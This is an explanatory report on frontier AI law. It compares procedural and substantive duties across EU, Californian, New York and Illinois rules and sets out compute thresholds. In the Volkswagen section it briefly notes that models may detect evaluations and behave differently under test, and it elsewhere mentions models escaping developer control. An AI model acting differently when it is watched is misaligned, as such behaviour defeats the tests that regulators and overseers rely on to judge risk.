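# Procedural and substantive duties in frontier AI regulation: testing models and reporting their capabilities to governments

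## The difference between procedural and substantive duties

Frontier AI regulation is the body of law and official policy that governs frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the companies that build them. A general-purpose model (US statutes use the term "foundation model") is trained on broad data and can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry. Legislators usually identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, according to a comparison of the main laws by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The European Union uses a default threshold of 10²⁵, but its regulator can include models below it and exempt models above it.

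These laws impose procedural and substantive duties. A procedural duty requires a developer to carry out a process, such as testing a model, documenting the tests, reporting them or following a plan, whatever the result. A substantive duty requires a developer to achieve or avoid a result, such as keeping a model's risk below a set level. A developer that tests a model carefully, finds it dangerous, reports the finding and releases the model anyway has met a procedural duty to test and report but broken a substantive duty to keep dangerous models off the market. A developer that releases a harmless model without testing it has broken only the procedural duty.

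### Why governments depend on developers

A capability is something a model can do, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out why a laboratory procedure failed. Developers train a model on a vast quantity of data and then have to find out which capabilities it has learned, mainly through model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluator might ask the model a fixed set of questions, give it a long task and software tools, or compare how well people do a job with and without its help. The score depends heavily on elicitation, which is the evaluator's effort to bring out the model's full ability through better prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluator did too little to elicit it.

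Governments can see little of this for themselves. Before release, a model is a file of numerical parameters, called weights, on computers that the developer owns or rents. Outsiders can estimate how much computation went into it, but the developer has the records. The count under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Thorough evaluation also needs access that a paying customer does not have. According to METR's summary of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to help developers comply with the EU AI Act, evaluators may need the model's internal activations, its written-out reasoning, a version with minimal safeguards, information about the training data and the results of earlier tests.

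The company that tests a model holds most of the knowledge about what it can do. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) says that developers know their models' limitations and failure modes, and suggests that commercial confidentiality prevents much of that knowledge from being shared. Voluntary publication has only partly filled this gap. In the opening findings of the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers already publish safety frameworks, but found that not all of them give consistent and sufficient information.

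Reed and colleagues point out that developers do not know how customers will use a model, and that a business which adapts one for a bank, for example, may create risks that nobody earlier in the supply chain foresaw. A government that reads only developers' reports will therefore learn much more about the model than about its uses.

### Rules for planning, acting and output

The distinction between process and result is older than AI regulation. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's activity at which the government intervenes. A firm plans, then acts, and its actions produce outputs, some of which matter to the public, such as clean or dirty air and safe or contaminated food. All regulation ultimately aims to affect those outputs, but a rule can apply at any of the three stages.

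Management-based regulation applies at the planning stage. The government requires a firm to analyse its own risks, write a plan that meets general criteria and, in the versions relevant here, follow it. Officials sometimes approve the plan in advance or send auditors afterwards. At the acting stage, the government specifies equipment the firm must use or steps it must take, which Coglianese and Lazer call technology-based regulation. At the output stage, a performance standard sets a measurable result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it.

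One of their case studies is meat safety. US inspectors had long examined carcasses by sight and smell, which rarely detects microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued rules requiring meat and poultry plants to adopt Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each plant maps its process from the moment food enters the building, identifies the points where it can control a hazard, and sets a limit for each. It also writes down how often it will check each point and what it will do when a reading exceeds the limit. The department does not approve these plans beforehand, but its inspectors can read the plans and records and take samples. By contrast, a cap on bacteria in the finished meat would be a performance standard, and an order to heat the meat to a given temperature would prescribe the means. American regulators had already required similar planning in 1992 at plants that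 handle hazardous chemicals, in response to the 1984 accident in Bhopal, India, that killed more than 2,000 people.

Other scholars have called this approach "enforced self-regulation" or "process-based" regulation. Coglianese and Crum extend it to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*, comparing such rules to a leash that gives a technology room to move while a person holds the other end.

Management-based rules create procedural duties, and performance standards create substantive ones. Rules that prescribe specific means are harder to classify. An order to install a particular filter regulates the product itself, so many lawyers would call it substantive. But if the test is whether the duty depends on a result, the order is procedural, because a developer that installs the filter has complied even if the filter fails.

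Disclosure duties do not have their own stage, and Coglianese and Lazer classify them by purpose. If a legislature simply wants the public to have the information, disclosure is the goal of the regulation, and the legislature must still choose a means of securing it, such as a standard label. If it expects managers to take a risk more seriously after having to gather the figures, disclosure is an elementary form of management-based regulation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has elements of both. The legislature declared that it intended to create more transparency and added, in the text reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks.

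Liability resembles a performance standard because a developer owes nothing until its model has contributed to harm. But legal responsibility for a machine or an agent is not absolute, as Reed and colleagues note. It depends on whether someone could have foreseen the harm and what precautions they took, so courts often examine the process that led to the harm as well as the harm itself. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) groups liability with performance standards as flexible instruments that governments would struggle to monitor and enforce for models with so many uses.

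### Five rules against one danger

The types are easier to tell apart when they address the same problem. Imagine a model that could help a person without specialist training to make a biological weapon. A legislature could write any of these rules against it (the figures are illustrative):

- Management-based rule: "A developer shall define the level of biological capability at which its model could contribute to mass casualties, test the model against that level before release, state in writing what safeguards it will apply above the level, and follow what it has written."
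- Prescribed means: "A developer shall remove from its training data every paper on the agency's list of hazardous virology research, and shall run an approved filter on all conversations with the model."
- Performance standard: "A developer shall not release a model if novices who use it succeed at the agency's harmless stand-in laboratory tasks more than 10 percentage points more often than novices who have only the internet."
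- Disclosure duty: "On or before the day of release, a developer shall publish a summary of its biological tests and their results, and shall send the full record to the agency."
- Liability rule: "A developer whose model materially contributes to a biological attack shall compensate the victims, unless it took reasonable precautions."

Suppose a developer removes the listed papers and installs the approved filter, runs the laboratory trial, finds that novices do 25 points better with the model, and releases it. The developer breaches the performance standard on the day of release, whether or not anyone is ever harmed. It has complied with the prescribed means, even if users learn within a week how to word questions to get past the filter. It has met the disclosure duty as long as it published the 25-point figure and submitted the record.

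Under the management-based rule, whether the release is lawful depends on the developer's own document. If the company set its danger level at 30 points, the release is lawful. If it set the level at 20 and promised safeguards that it then left out, the release is a violation. Under the liability rule, nobody has a claim until an attack happens, although the prospect of paying damages may have influenced the company's decisions long before then.

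The performance standard in this example relies on a proxy. Nobody can count biological attacks before a model is released, so the agency measures success at harmless tasks and assumes that it indicates the danger. Coglianese and Lazer's definition allows for this, since it covers proxies for a social output as well as the output itself. A car crash test is also a proxy. But using a proxy adds a procedure to the substantive rule. Someone has to specify the trial, recruit the novices and run the trial properly, and a developer that runs it badly can appear to comply.

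### Duties that mix process and result

Laws often combine both types of duty in a single sentence, and a common example is a duty to test "adequately". A developer might ask its model fifty virology questions, record fifty refusals and report that it found no biological capability. The developer has tested its model, but a competent evaluator would have suspected that the refusals concealed knowledge and tested again, with tools, on a version without the refusal training. An authority can treat the developer's testing as a breach of the duty to test adequately, but only after forming its own view of what good testing involves.

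A duty to test adequately is still procedural. A developer that tests well and discovers a dangerous model has fully complied, because the duty sets a standard for the tests but doesn't limit what they may reveal. The Code of Practice sets this kind of standard when it calls for evaluators to have adequate access, information, time and staff. Coglianese and Lazer saw the same difficulty of defining adequacy in factories and food plants, and traced part of the complexity of management-based regulation to "ambiguity over what constitutes 'good management'".

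A duty to keep risk at an "acceptable" level is substantive if the government sets the level, but under the Code of Practice the developer proposes it. The Code deals with systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale harm arising from the most capable general-purpose models. According to METR, a company that signs the Code writes a framework explaining how it determines whether such a risk is acceptable. Before it places a model on the EU market, it also sends a model report justifying its conclusion to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. The duty still concerns a result, since a company that cannot justify the risk under its own standard cannot write the report that the Code requires.

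Meat plants also choose the limits at their own control points, but they must meet a standard they did not choose, because a plant that ships contaminated food violates the rules however good its paperwork. For AI developers in Europe, the nearest equivalent is the AI Office's willingness to reject a company's idea of acceptable risk. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists powers the office can use to enforce its view: demanding documents, obtaining access to models, requiring companies to reduce a risk, and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

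The American state laws mix procedural and substantive duties in a different way. California's statute, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. In it, the developer explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The New York and Illinois laws use the same formula. They list the subjects that a framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors, but set no minimum for any of them.

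Once a company has written that it will not release a model above a certain threshold without certain safeguards, the statutes make that promise a substantive duty. Breaking it can cost up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois. The company can still rewrite the promise, but the New York and Illinois statutes require it to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit, which METR interprets as a check on whether the developer followed the required processes and its own framework, not on whether its models are safe.

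### The main instruments and their dates

The EU's duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Days before that date, amendments to the EU AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus came into force. They postponed duties on many "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category in the Act, to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They did not change the date for general-purpose models, and Wilson Sonsini confirms that the AI Office's powers began on 2 August.

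California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's RAISE Act was originally due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, but a 2026 amendment set the date at 1 January 2027. Illinois's Act takes effect on the same day, except for its framework and audit requirements, which start one year later. The Act sets no later date for incident reports or for transparency reports, the public documents that accompany a new model.

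Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme for early government access to certain models. According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), the agencies had until 1 August 2026 to do so.

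| Instrument | Takes effect | Who receives information | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | AI Office | Yes; signing the Code of Practice is optional |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | The public; California Office of Emergency Services | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The public; an office within the Department of Financial Services | Yes |
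| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | The public; Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | Yes |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Signed 2 June 2026; voluntary scheme due by 1 August 2026 | Federal government | No |

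## Choosing between a process duty and an outcome standard

The laws on frontier models in the EU, California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on process duties, which are procedural duties to test, plan and report. The legislatures of California and New York each passed a bill with an outcome standard, a substantive duty to keep a model's risk from becoming unreasonable. California's governor vetoed that state's bill, and New York removed the standard from its law before the law took effect.

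### Conditions that favour each kind of duty

Coglianese and Lazer argue that any type of rule would work if a government could learn everything and enforce anything for free. Officials could list required equipment in endless detail, or put an exact price on every harmful output. But real agencies have limited money and staff, so the best rule depends on which information is expensive for them to get.

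One cost is measuring the result, or a proxy that tracks it closely. Where measurement is cheap, a performance standard is practical. It usually costs firms less than prescribed equipment because each firm can look for its own cheapest solution. The measurement can be indirect. For example, an inspector can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from what goes into the plant, without a detector in the chimney.

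The choice also depends on how much firms' operations vary between sites and over time. If operations are similar and stable, an agency can study them once and prescribe the means. If they differ or change quickly, and the result is also hard to measure, neither prescribing the means nor setting an outcome standard works well. Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest case for management-based regulation in these conditions.

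A company knows more than its regulator, but it has little motive to spend money on public safety or reveal what it knows. The choice between a process duty and an outcome standard therefore can't rest on the company's knowledge alone, because that knowledge helps only if the rule makes the company use it.

By these criteria, frontier AI is a natural candidate for management-based regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called current evaluation techniques "nascent and ad hoc" and warned that scores on exams written for humans may be a poor guide to what a model can do in real use. Development methods also change quickly. In the nine months between the California veto and the report, developers went from relying mainly on larger training runs to also giving models more computation while they answer. A technical rule written in 2024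 that covered only training would have missed much of that progress.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts twelve companies with published frontier safety policies as of December 2025, few enough for an agency to study each one closely. Coglianese and Lazer found that the number of firms and the regulator's budget mattered in fish processing, where the better-funded Canadian regulator approved each plant's safety plan in advance while its American counterpart checked plans only afterwards.

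A legislature can choose differently for each danger. Coglianese and Lazer note that a regulatory problem often has several components, some easier to measure than others, and that their analysis can apply to each separately. An agency might be able to measure how much a model helps novices with laboratory work long before it can measure the chance that a model will escape its developer's control. It could set a limit on that help and require a management process for the risk of escape.

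### The case for procedural duties

Supporters of procedural duties base much of their case on how varied AI is. Coglianese and Crum point out that to write a fixed rule, a regulator must generalise about a fairly stable group of products whose problems have well-understood causes. AI models differ in design, training data and uses, and developers keep changing them, so a fixed rule can easily fail to prevent the harm it targets. For example, if a legislature banned the use of race as a variable, a model could still learn to discriminate from postcodes that correlate with race. A uniform performance test suits a narrow product such as an AI-assisted car brake, which can be tested like any other brake. But they argue that a general-purpose model's harmful outputs are often too numerous or too hard to define for an outside regulator to monitor.

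A procedural duty can require the company to look for dangers that the legislature never thought of. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a self-driving test car that killed a woman crossing a dark street in Arizona in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not establish whether she was a pedestrian, a cyclist or an unknown object. They suggest that if the law had required outside review of the company's safety plan, a reviewer might have asked for more testing at night. This is speculation, but it shows the kind of gap that a legislator would be unlikely to foresee and a planning rule might close.

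Coglianese and Crum write about all of AI, from film recommendations to cancer screening. Their argument is somewhat weaker when a law covers only a few catastrophic dangers, because the regulator has fewer outputs to define. They also accept that prescriptive rules can accompany a management system where a risk is well specified. For instance, a law could require a chatbot to give crisis hotline details when a user asks for instructions for self-harm.

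Procedural duties can also produce the knowledge a government would need to set a limit later. Bommasani and colleagues recommend an approach they call "trust but verify", which combines industry expertise with independent checks. They adopt the idea of an "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific report on AI safety. A government that acts early may impose measures that prove useless, while one that waits for stronger evidence may act too late. To address this, they propose measures that generate evidence, including public disclosure, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm after release.

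Bommasani and colleagues use historical examples to explain why they want outsiders to check what companies report. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research into their products, and energy companies recorded climate risks in internal documents but misrepresented them during important policy debates. Bommasani and colleagues don't attribute the same motives to AI companies, and they take no position on any particular bill. They also don't treat a lack of past disasters as a reason to do nothing, observing that nobody needed to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. Their argument therefore supports disclosure and doesn't rule out a limit on risk.

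Companies have sometimes acted on their own procedures. Anthropic's safety policy ties stronger safeguards to a model's ability to help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass casualties. Bommasani and colleagues recount that in May 2025 the company added safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Anthropic, rather than any government, had set both the threshold and the consequence of reaching it, and could change either.

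### The case against procedural duties

A company can complete every required document without making its product safer. Coglianese and Lazer warn that a firm may treat planning as a "paper exercise" to avoid expensive measures that would work. They argue that, when companies' interests diverge from the public's, a regulator must be able to judge both the plan and its execution. A firm judged only on its plan may write a good one and leave the costly parts undone, while a firm judged only on execution may write a cheap, weak plan and follow it.

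Even an agency with inspectors on site can struggle to judge the quality of a company's safety work. The US Department of Agriculture has staff in every meat plant it regulates, but government auditors reported in 2002 that those inspectors generally lacked the technical expertise to evaluate microbial contamination and the plants' safety plans. An AI regulator would face a similar problem if its staff could confirm that a test report existed but could not tell whether the test was any good. Coglianese and Crum, who favour procedural duties, concede that companies may "go through the motions" unless somebody audits them.

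AI developers have an unusually strong incentive to do the minimum, because a bad test result may delay an expensive product. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites an argument by Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, that the high cost of pausing development encourages superficial compliance. Schuett proposes an internal audit team that checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. This helps if the company breaks its commitments, but does little if they were weak from the start.

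The more basic objection to a purely procedural law is that a developer can test a model thoroughly, find that it is dangerous and still release it. Supporters can reply that customers, courts and legislators can respond to the published results. But preventing the harm then depends on someone else having the legal power to act and using it in time.

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) see this as a failure of democracy. They found that the proposed EU AI Act required companies to manage risk but did not set an acceptable level of risk. It left the details to private standard-setting organisations, whose technical committees consist largely of industry employees. Hadfield and Clark accept this arrangement for questions such as how to build safe steam boilers, where almost everyone wants the same result, but reject it for questions that require a trade-off between public values,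 such as how much danger to accept in return for innovation.

Hadfield and Clark's criticism predates the final Act and its Code of Practice. The AI Office can reject a company's view of acceptable risk, which partly answers their objection, but the public decision they wanted will come only if officials use that power.

### The case for outcome standards

A substantive duty requires a government to make that decision openly. It also leaves companies free to find better safeguards and prevents them from using good paperwork to defend a bad result. But someone with technical knowledge must still translate the public goal into tests and safeguards, and most people with that knowledge work for developers.

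Hadfield and Clark propose to divide the work. A government would set the required outcomes and license private regulators, which could be companies or non-profit organisations. Each AI developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which would write detailed requirements, monitor the developer and penalise violations. The developer could switch to another regulator if it was cheaper or more efficient. To get and keep its licence, though, each regulator would have to show that its methods achieved the government's outcomes, so in theory regulators could not compete by offering weaker protection. (The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers are a related idea.)

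With self-driving cars, for example, the government might set a maximum accident rate. One private regulator could analyse driving data to detect dangerous behaviour, while a rival developed a different method. Officials would compare the accident rates of the fleets each regulator supervised, and could suspend a regulator whose fleets did badly. Hadfield and Clark hope competition would attract engineers and investment into regulatory technology, which they think governments are poor at developing. When they wrote the paper, Hadfield had ties to OpenAI and Clark had ties to Anthropic.

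They identify serious weaknesses in their own proposal. A market with only two or three developers could not support several competing regulators. A private regulator might help its paying clients cheat. Governments might also neglect their own oversight, as they did with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and with Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of its work, and its inspectors had repeatedly reported that oversight was inadequate.

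Frontier AI has few developers, so the first weakness applies directly. Measurement is an even greater problem. Officials can count road accidents and compare them between fleets, but they can't wait for several biological attacks before comparing private regulators. Hadfield and Clark allow governments to set principles as well as numbers, but officials would then have to judge whether a regulator had met them. The proposal works best where the government can already measure the outcome.

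### From principles to rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests changing the type of duty as knowledge improves. A principle is a broad requirement, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". A rule is specific, such as a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. This distinction is separate from the one between substantive and procedural duties, although a principle requiring developers to reduce risk to an acceptable level is substantive and a rule requiring them to follow a particular test protocol is procedural.

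Schuett and colleagues propose that the regulator start with principles and supervise developers closely. A developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system is safe enough, before deploying it. The regulator would judge the argument and order corrections where needed. They suggest that some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. As good practice became clearer and the regulator gained expertise, it would replace many of the principles with rules.

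They apply this to nine safety practices and find that some are ready for rules sooner than others. A government can already specify the categories of information that developers must report. It should specify much less about how developers prevent misuse, because the best techniques keep changing. For example, developers had long trained models to refuse harmful requests by rewarding answers that human raters preferred, but by 2024 researchers had evidence that acting directly on a model's internal representations might work better. A law that prescribed the older method could have discouraged developers from adopting the newer one.

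The plan depends on seven assumptions:

- Frontier AI risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still immature.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
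- Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

Schuett and colleagues say a more rule-based approach might be better if these assumptions are wrong. They also acknowledge that misaligned incentives can be a reason to favor either rules or principles. A company that can't be trusted to interpret a principle honestly may need firm rules, but it may also find ways to satisfy a rule while defeating its purpose.

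The plan depends most on the regulator's ability to judge a safety case. An official who can't tell a strong safety argument from a weak one will tend to accept the developer's interpretation of "acceptable", and the substantive duty will then work much like a procedural one. Schuett and colleagues therefore want governments to build expertise urgently, and they would apply this demanding system only to frontier developers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) adopts their approach in its recommendations for the UK and suggests that models trained with more computation could face stricter requirements.

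### Evidence from factories and food plants

Studies of pollution provide some of the best evidence that procedural duties can improve results. During the 1990s, 14 US states adopted management-based rules for toxic chemicals, which required plants to review their production processes and develop their own goals and procedures for reducing risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared changes over time at just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, some covered by such rules and some not. The regulated plants reduced the total weight of their toxic releases by more than the others did, and were more likely to take steps to cut pollution at its source.

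Two other findings are similar. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* compares states that adopted pollution-prevention programmes at different times, and finds strong evidence that these programmes can affect toxic releases. Coglianese and Crum also cite research showing that foodborne illness fell after food producers had to adopt hazard plans.

Comparing plants in different states gives better evidence than a before-and-after figure, because a national trend would affect both groups. It is still weaker evidence than a randomised trial, since the states that adopted the rules may have differed from the others in ways that also reduced pollution. The figures on releases also come from the plants' own reports to a federal inventory.

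Applying the result to AI requires more caution. The Massachusetts law, as Coglianese and Lazer describe it, required plants to make plans but not to follow them, and kept the plans from the public. A plant might follow its plan anyway, because using less of a chemical can save money. Delaying a model because it failed a safety test costs money, so an AI developer has less reason to follow an optional plan. Bennear measured average changes across thousands of plants, whereas the main concern with frontier AI is a rare disaster that might involve one company.

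### Volkswagen and the limits of testing

The Volkswagen scandal shows how a performance standard can fail. The US Clean Air Act requires manufacturers to certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that their vehicles meet emission limits, as the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains. Volkswagen installed software that recognised the official test and turned the emission controls fully on only during it. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, which harm health. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 of these diesel vehicles in the US, from model years 2009 to 2016.

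The deception lasted nearly seven years. It came to light after a West Virginia University team and the International Council on Clean Transportation independently tested Volkswagen diesels in 2014 and measured raised emissions in real use, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The EPA formally accused the company in September 2015, and a week later the agency announced it would add screening for such software to its compliance checks. In 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements. Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* puts a separate judgment against the company at $14.7 billion.

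The EPA had already faced a similar problem with heavy trucks. In the 1990s, truck engines had to meet an emission limit in a laboratory test that averaged results over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. Manufacturers programmed engines to pass the test and then change settings during long stretches on the road. Coglianese and Nash report that the engines emitted more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The EPA sued in 1998, and the manufacturers settled for $83 million.

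Both cases were failures of detection. The limit was still useful, because once researchers had measured Volkswagen's cars on the road, nobody could seriously argue that emissions 40 times too high complied. A dispute over whether a company's safety plan was good enough would probably have been harder to settle. But the limit protected the public only as well as the test detected violations, and the manufacturers knew in advance what the test would be.

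An AI developer could likewise train a model to do well on a regulator's test without making it safer in use. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* calls the general problem "teaching to the test". An AI model may also behave differently during a test without anyone writing the equivalent of Volkswagen's software. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them, so a test may underestimate the harm they could do after release. Procedural duties have the same weakness, since developers' reports depend on the same tests. But under a performance standard, the score determines whether a release is lawful, so developers have a stronger reason to distort it.

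Meat regulation combines process duties with outcome standards. The Department of Agriculture requires plants to plan for hazards and sets limits for E. coli and Salmonella. The limits are not enough on their own, because inspectors test only a few samples and some meat leaves the plant before the laboratory results arrive. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the department had exceeded its authority with the Salmonella limit, because the test partly measured contamination already on the meat when it reached the plant. An outcome standard for AI would raise a similar question of responsibility if another company's modifications helped make a model dangerous.

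### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in August 2024. The bill combined procedural and substantive duties. It required developers to write and follow a safety protocol, test their models and hire an outside auditor every year. They also had to take reasonable care to prevent a model from posing an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill prohibited them from releasing a model that posed such a risk.

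The bill did not define unreasonable risk numerically, so its ban on release was a substantive duty but not a performance standard. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how closely it followed that protocol, how its practices compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it investigated risks. Much of the evidence about the outcome would therefore have concerned the developer's process. Still, the ban would have given the state a legal basis to act against a dangerous model even if its developer had completed all the required steps.

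Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to even basic uses of a large model, whether or not people were using it in a high-risk setting. He wrote that any solution should rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

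Most of these objections concern the bill's scope and the evidence behind it, so they would apply almost as well to a procedural law with the same coverage. Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, responded that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from US policymakers.

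Newsom had asked three academic and policy leaders to advise the state, and Bommasani and colleagues published the resulting report in June 2025. Three months later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which replaced SB 1047's limit on unreasonable risk with disclosure and a duty to publish and follow a safety framework. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for covering only models trained with very large amounts of computation, but he accepted the same focus in SB 53, which imposed lighter duties.

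### The deployment ban in New York's RAISE Act

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm included the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage. The ban did not mention reasonable care, so a developer that had tested carefully but misjudged the danger could have broken it.

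Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators that they would amend it. The 2026 amendments brought the text close to SB 53 and removed the deployment ban. Hochul said she wanted to build on California's framework and give the leading technology states a common standard while the federal government failed to act. Consistency helps companies that would otherwise have to follow different rules in each state. The two states could also have achieved it by sharing a ban, but California had already chosen a law without one.

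The original Act would have let New York's attorney general sue over the release of an unreasonably dangerous model even if the developer had tested it properly and followed its own safety plan. Under the amended Act, the attorney general can sue only over other violations, such as a false statement, a missing report or a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

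## Deciding which developers, models and dangers are covered

A legislature makes three choices about the scope of a frontier AI law. It sets a threshold for the model, usually an amount of training computation. It can add a threshold for the developer, such as revenue or spending on AI, so that small companies have lighter duties or none. It also lists the dangers that developers must assess. Even a very dangerous model can be exempt from a duty if it or its developer is below a threshold, or if the danger it poses is not on the list.

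### Thresholds for models and developers

The EU AI Act relies on a default threshold of 10²⁵ training operations and on its regulator's decisions about particular models. It sets no threshold for the developer.

California classifies developers by computing power and revenue. A company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer". It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Both kinds of developer must publish a transparency report with a new frontier model, but only large ones must write a safety framework and disclose their risk assessments. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill's revenue threshold was originally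 $100 million, and legislators raised it to answer the bill's opponents.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill drafted in July, would cover a company only if it met separate tests for revenue and spending, each totalled over the previous 36 months. A large developer would have to publish a framework and hire a compliance auditor. A very large one would also need a licensed outside organisation to assess whether its safeguards are adequate.

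| Law or bill | Model threshold (training operations) | Developer threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵; regulators can designate smaller models | None |
| California, New York, Illinois | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the heavier duties |
| FRONTIER Act (July text), large developer | 10²⁶ | Over 36 months: more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending |
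| FRONTIER Act (July text), very large developer | 10²⁶ | Over 36 months: more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |

The combination matters most for young companies. Suppose a laboratory has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and, over three years, has spent $2 billion and earned $90 million in revenue. It would be a large developer under the July bill but not in California. If it had spent the same amount and sold nothing, it would not be a large developer under either definition.

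Representative Lori Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act in November 2026. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report one change to its scope, the addition of a new danger called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more powerful successor by itself. The revenue and spending figures in the table come from the July text.

### Counting the operations

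Engineers estimate the computation in a model's main training run, called pretraining, with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

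A model with 4 × 10¹¹ parameters (400 billion), trained on 3 × 10¹³ tokens (30 trillion), therefore needs about

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is more than seven times the EU threshold but below the American one. Suppose the developer then spends another 4 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when it succeeds at tasks. If the law counts this later training, the total is 1.12 × 10²⁶, which is above both thresholds.

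California's total includes computation used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. Illinois and the July FRONTIER Act also count later training, and New York's amended Act closely follows California's definition. The EU threshold applies to cumulative training computation, although this model passes it with pretraining alone.

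It is still partly unclear which computation counts toward a threshold. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask whether a developer should count the computation it used to generate synthetic training data, or a failed run that it restarted from an earlier point. If half of the later training in this example were synthetic data generation and the law excluded it, the total would fall to 9.2 × 10²⁵ operations and the model would no longer be a frontier model in California. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to exploit such ambiguities to stay just below a threshold. They also warn that states with similar definitions could count computation differently, so that the same model is covered in one state but not in another.

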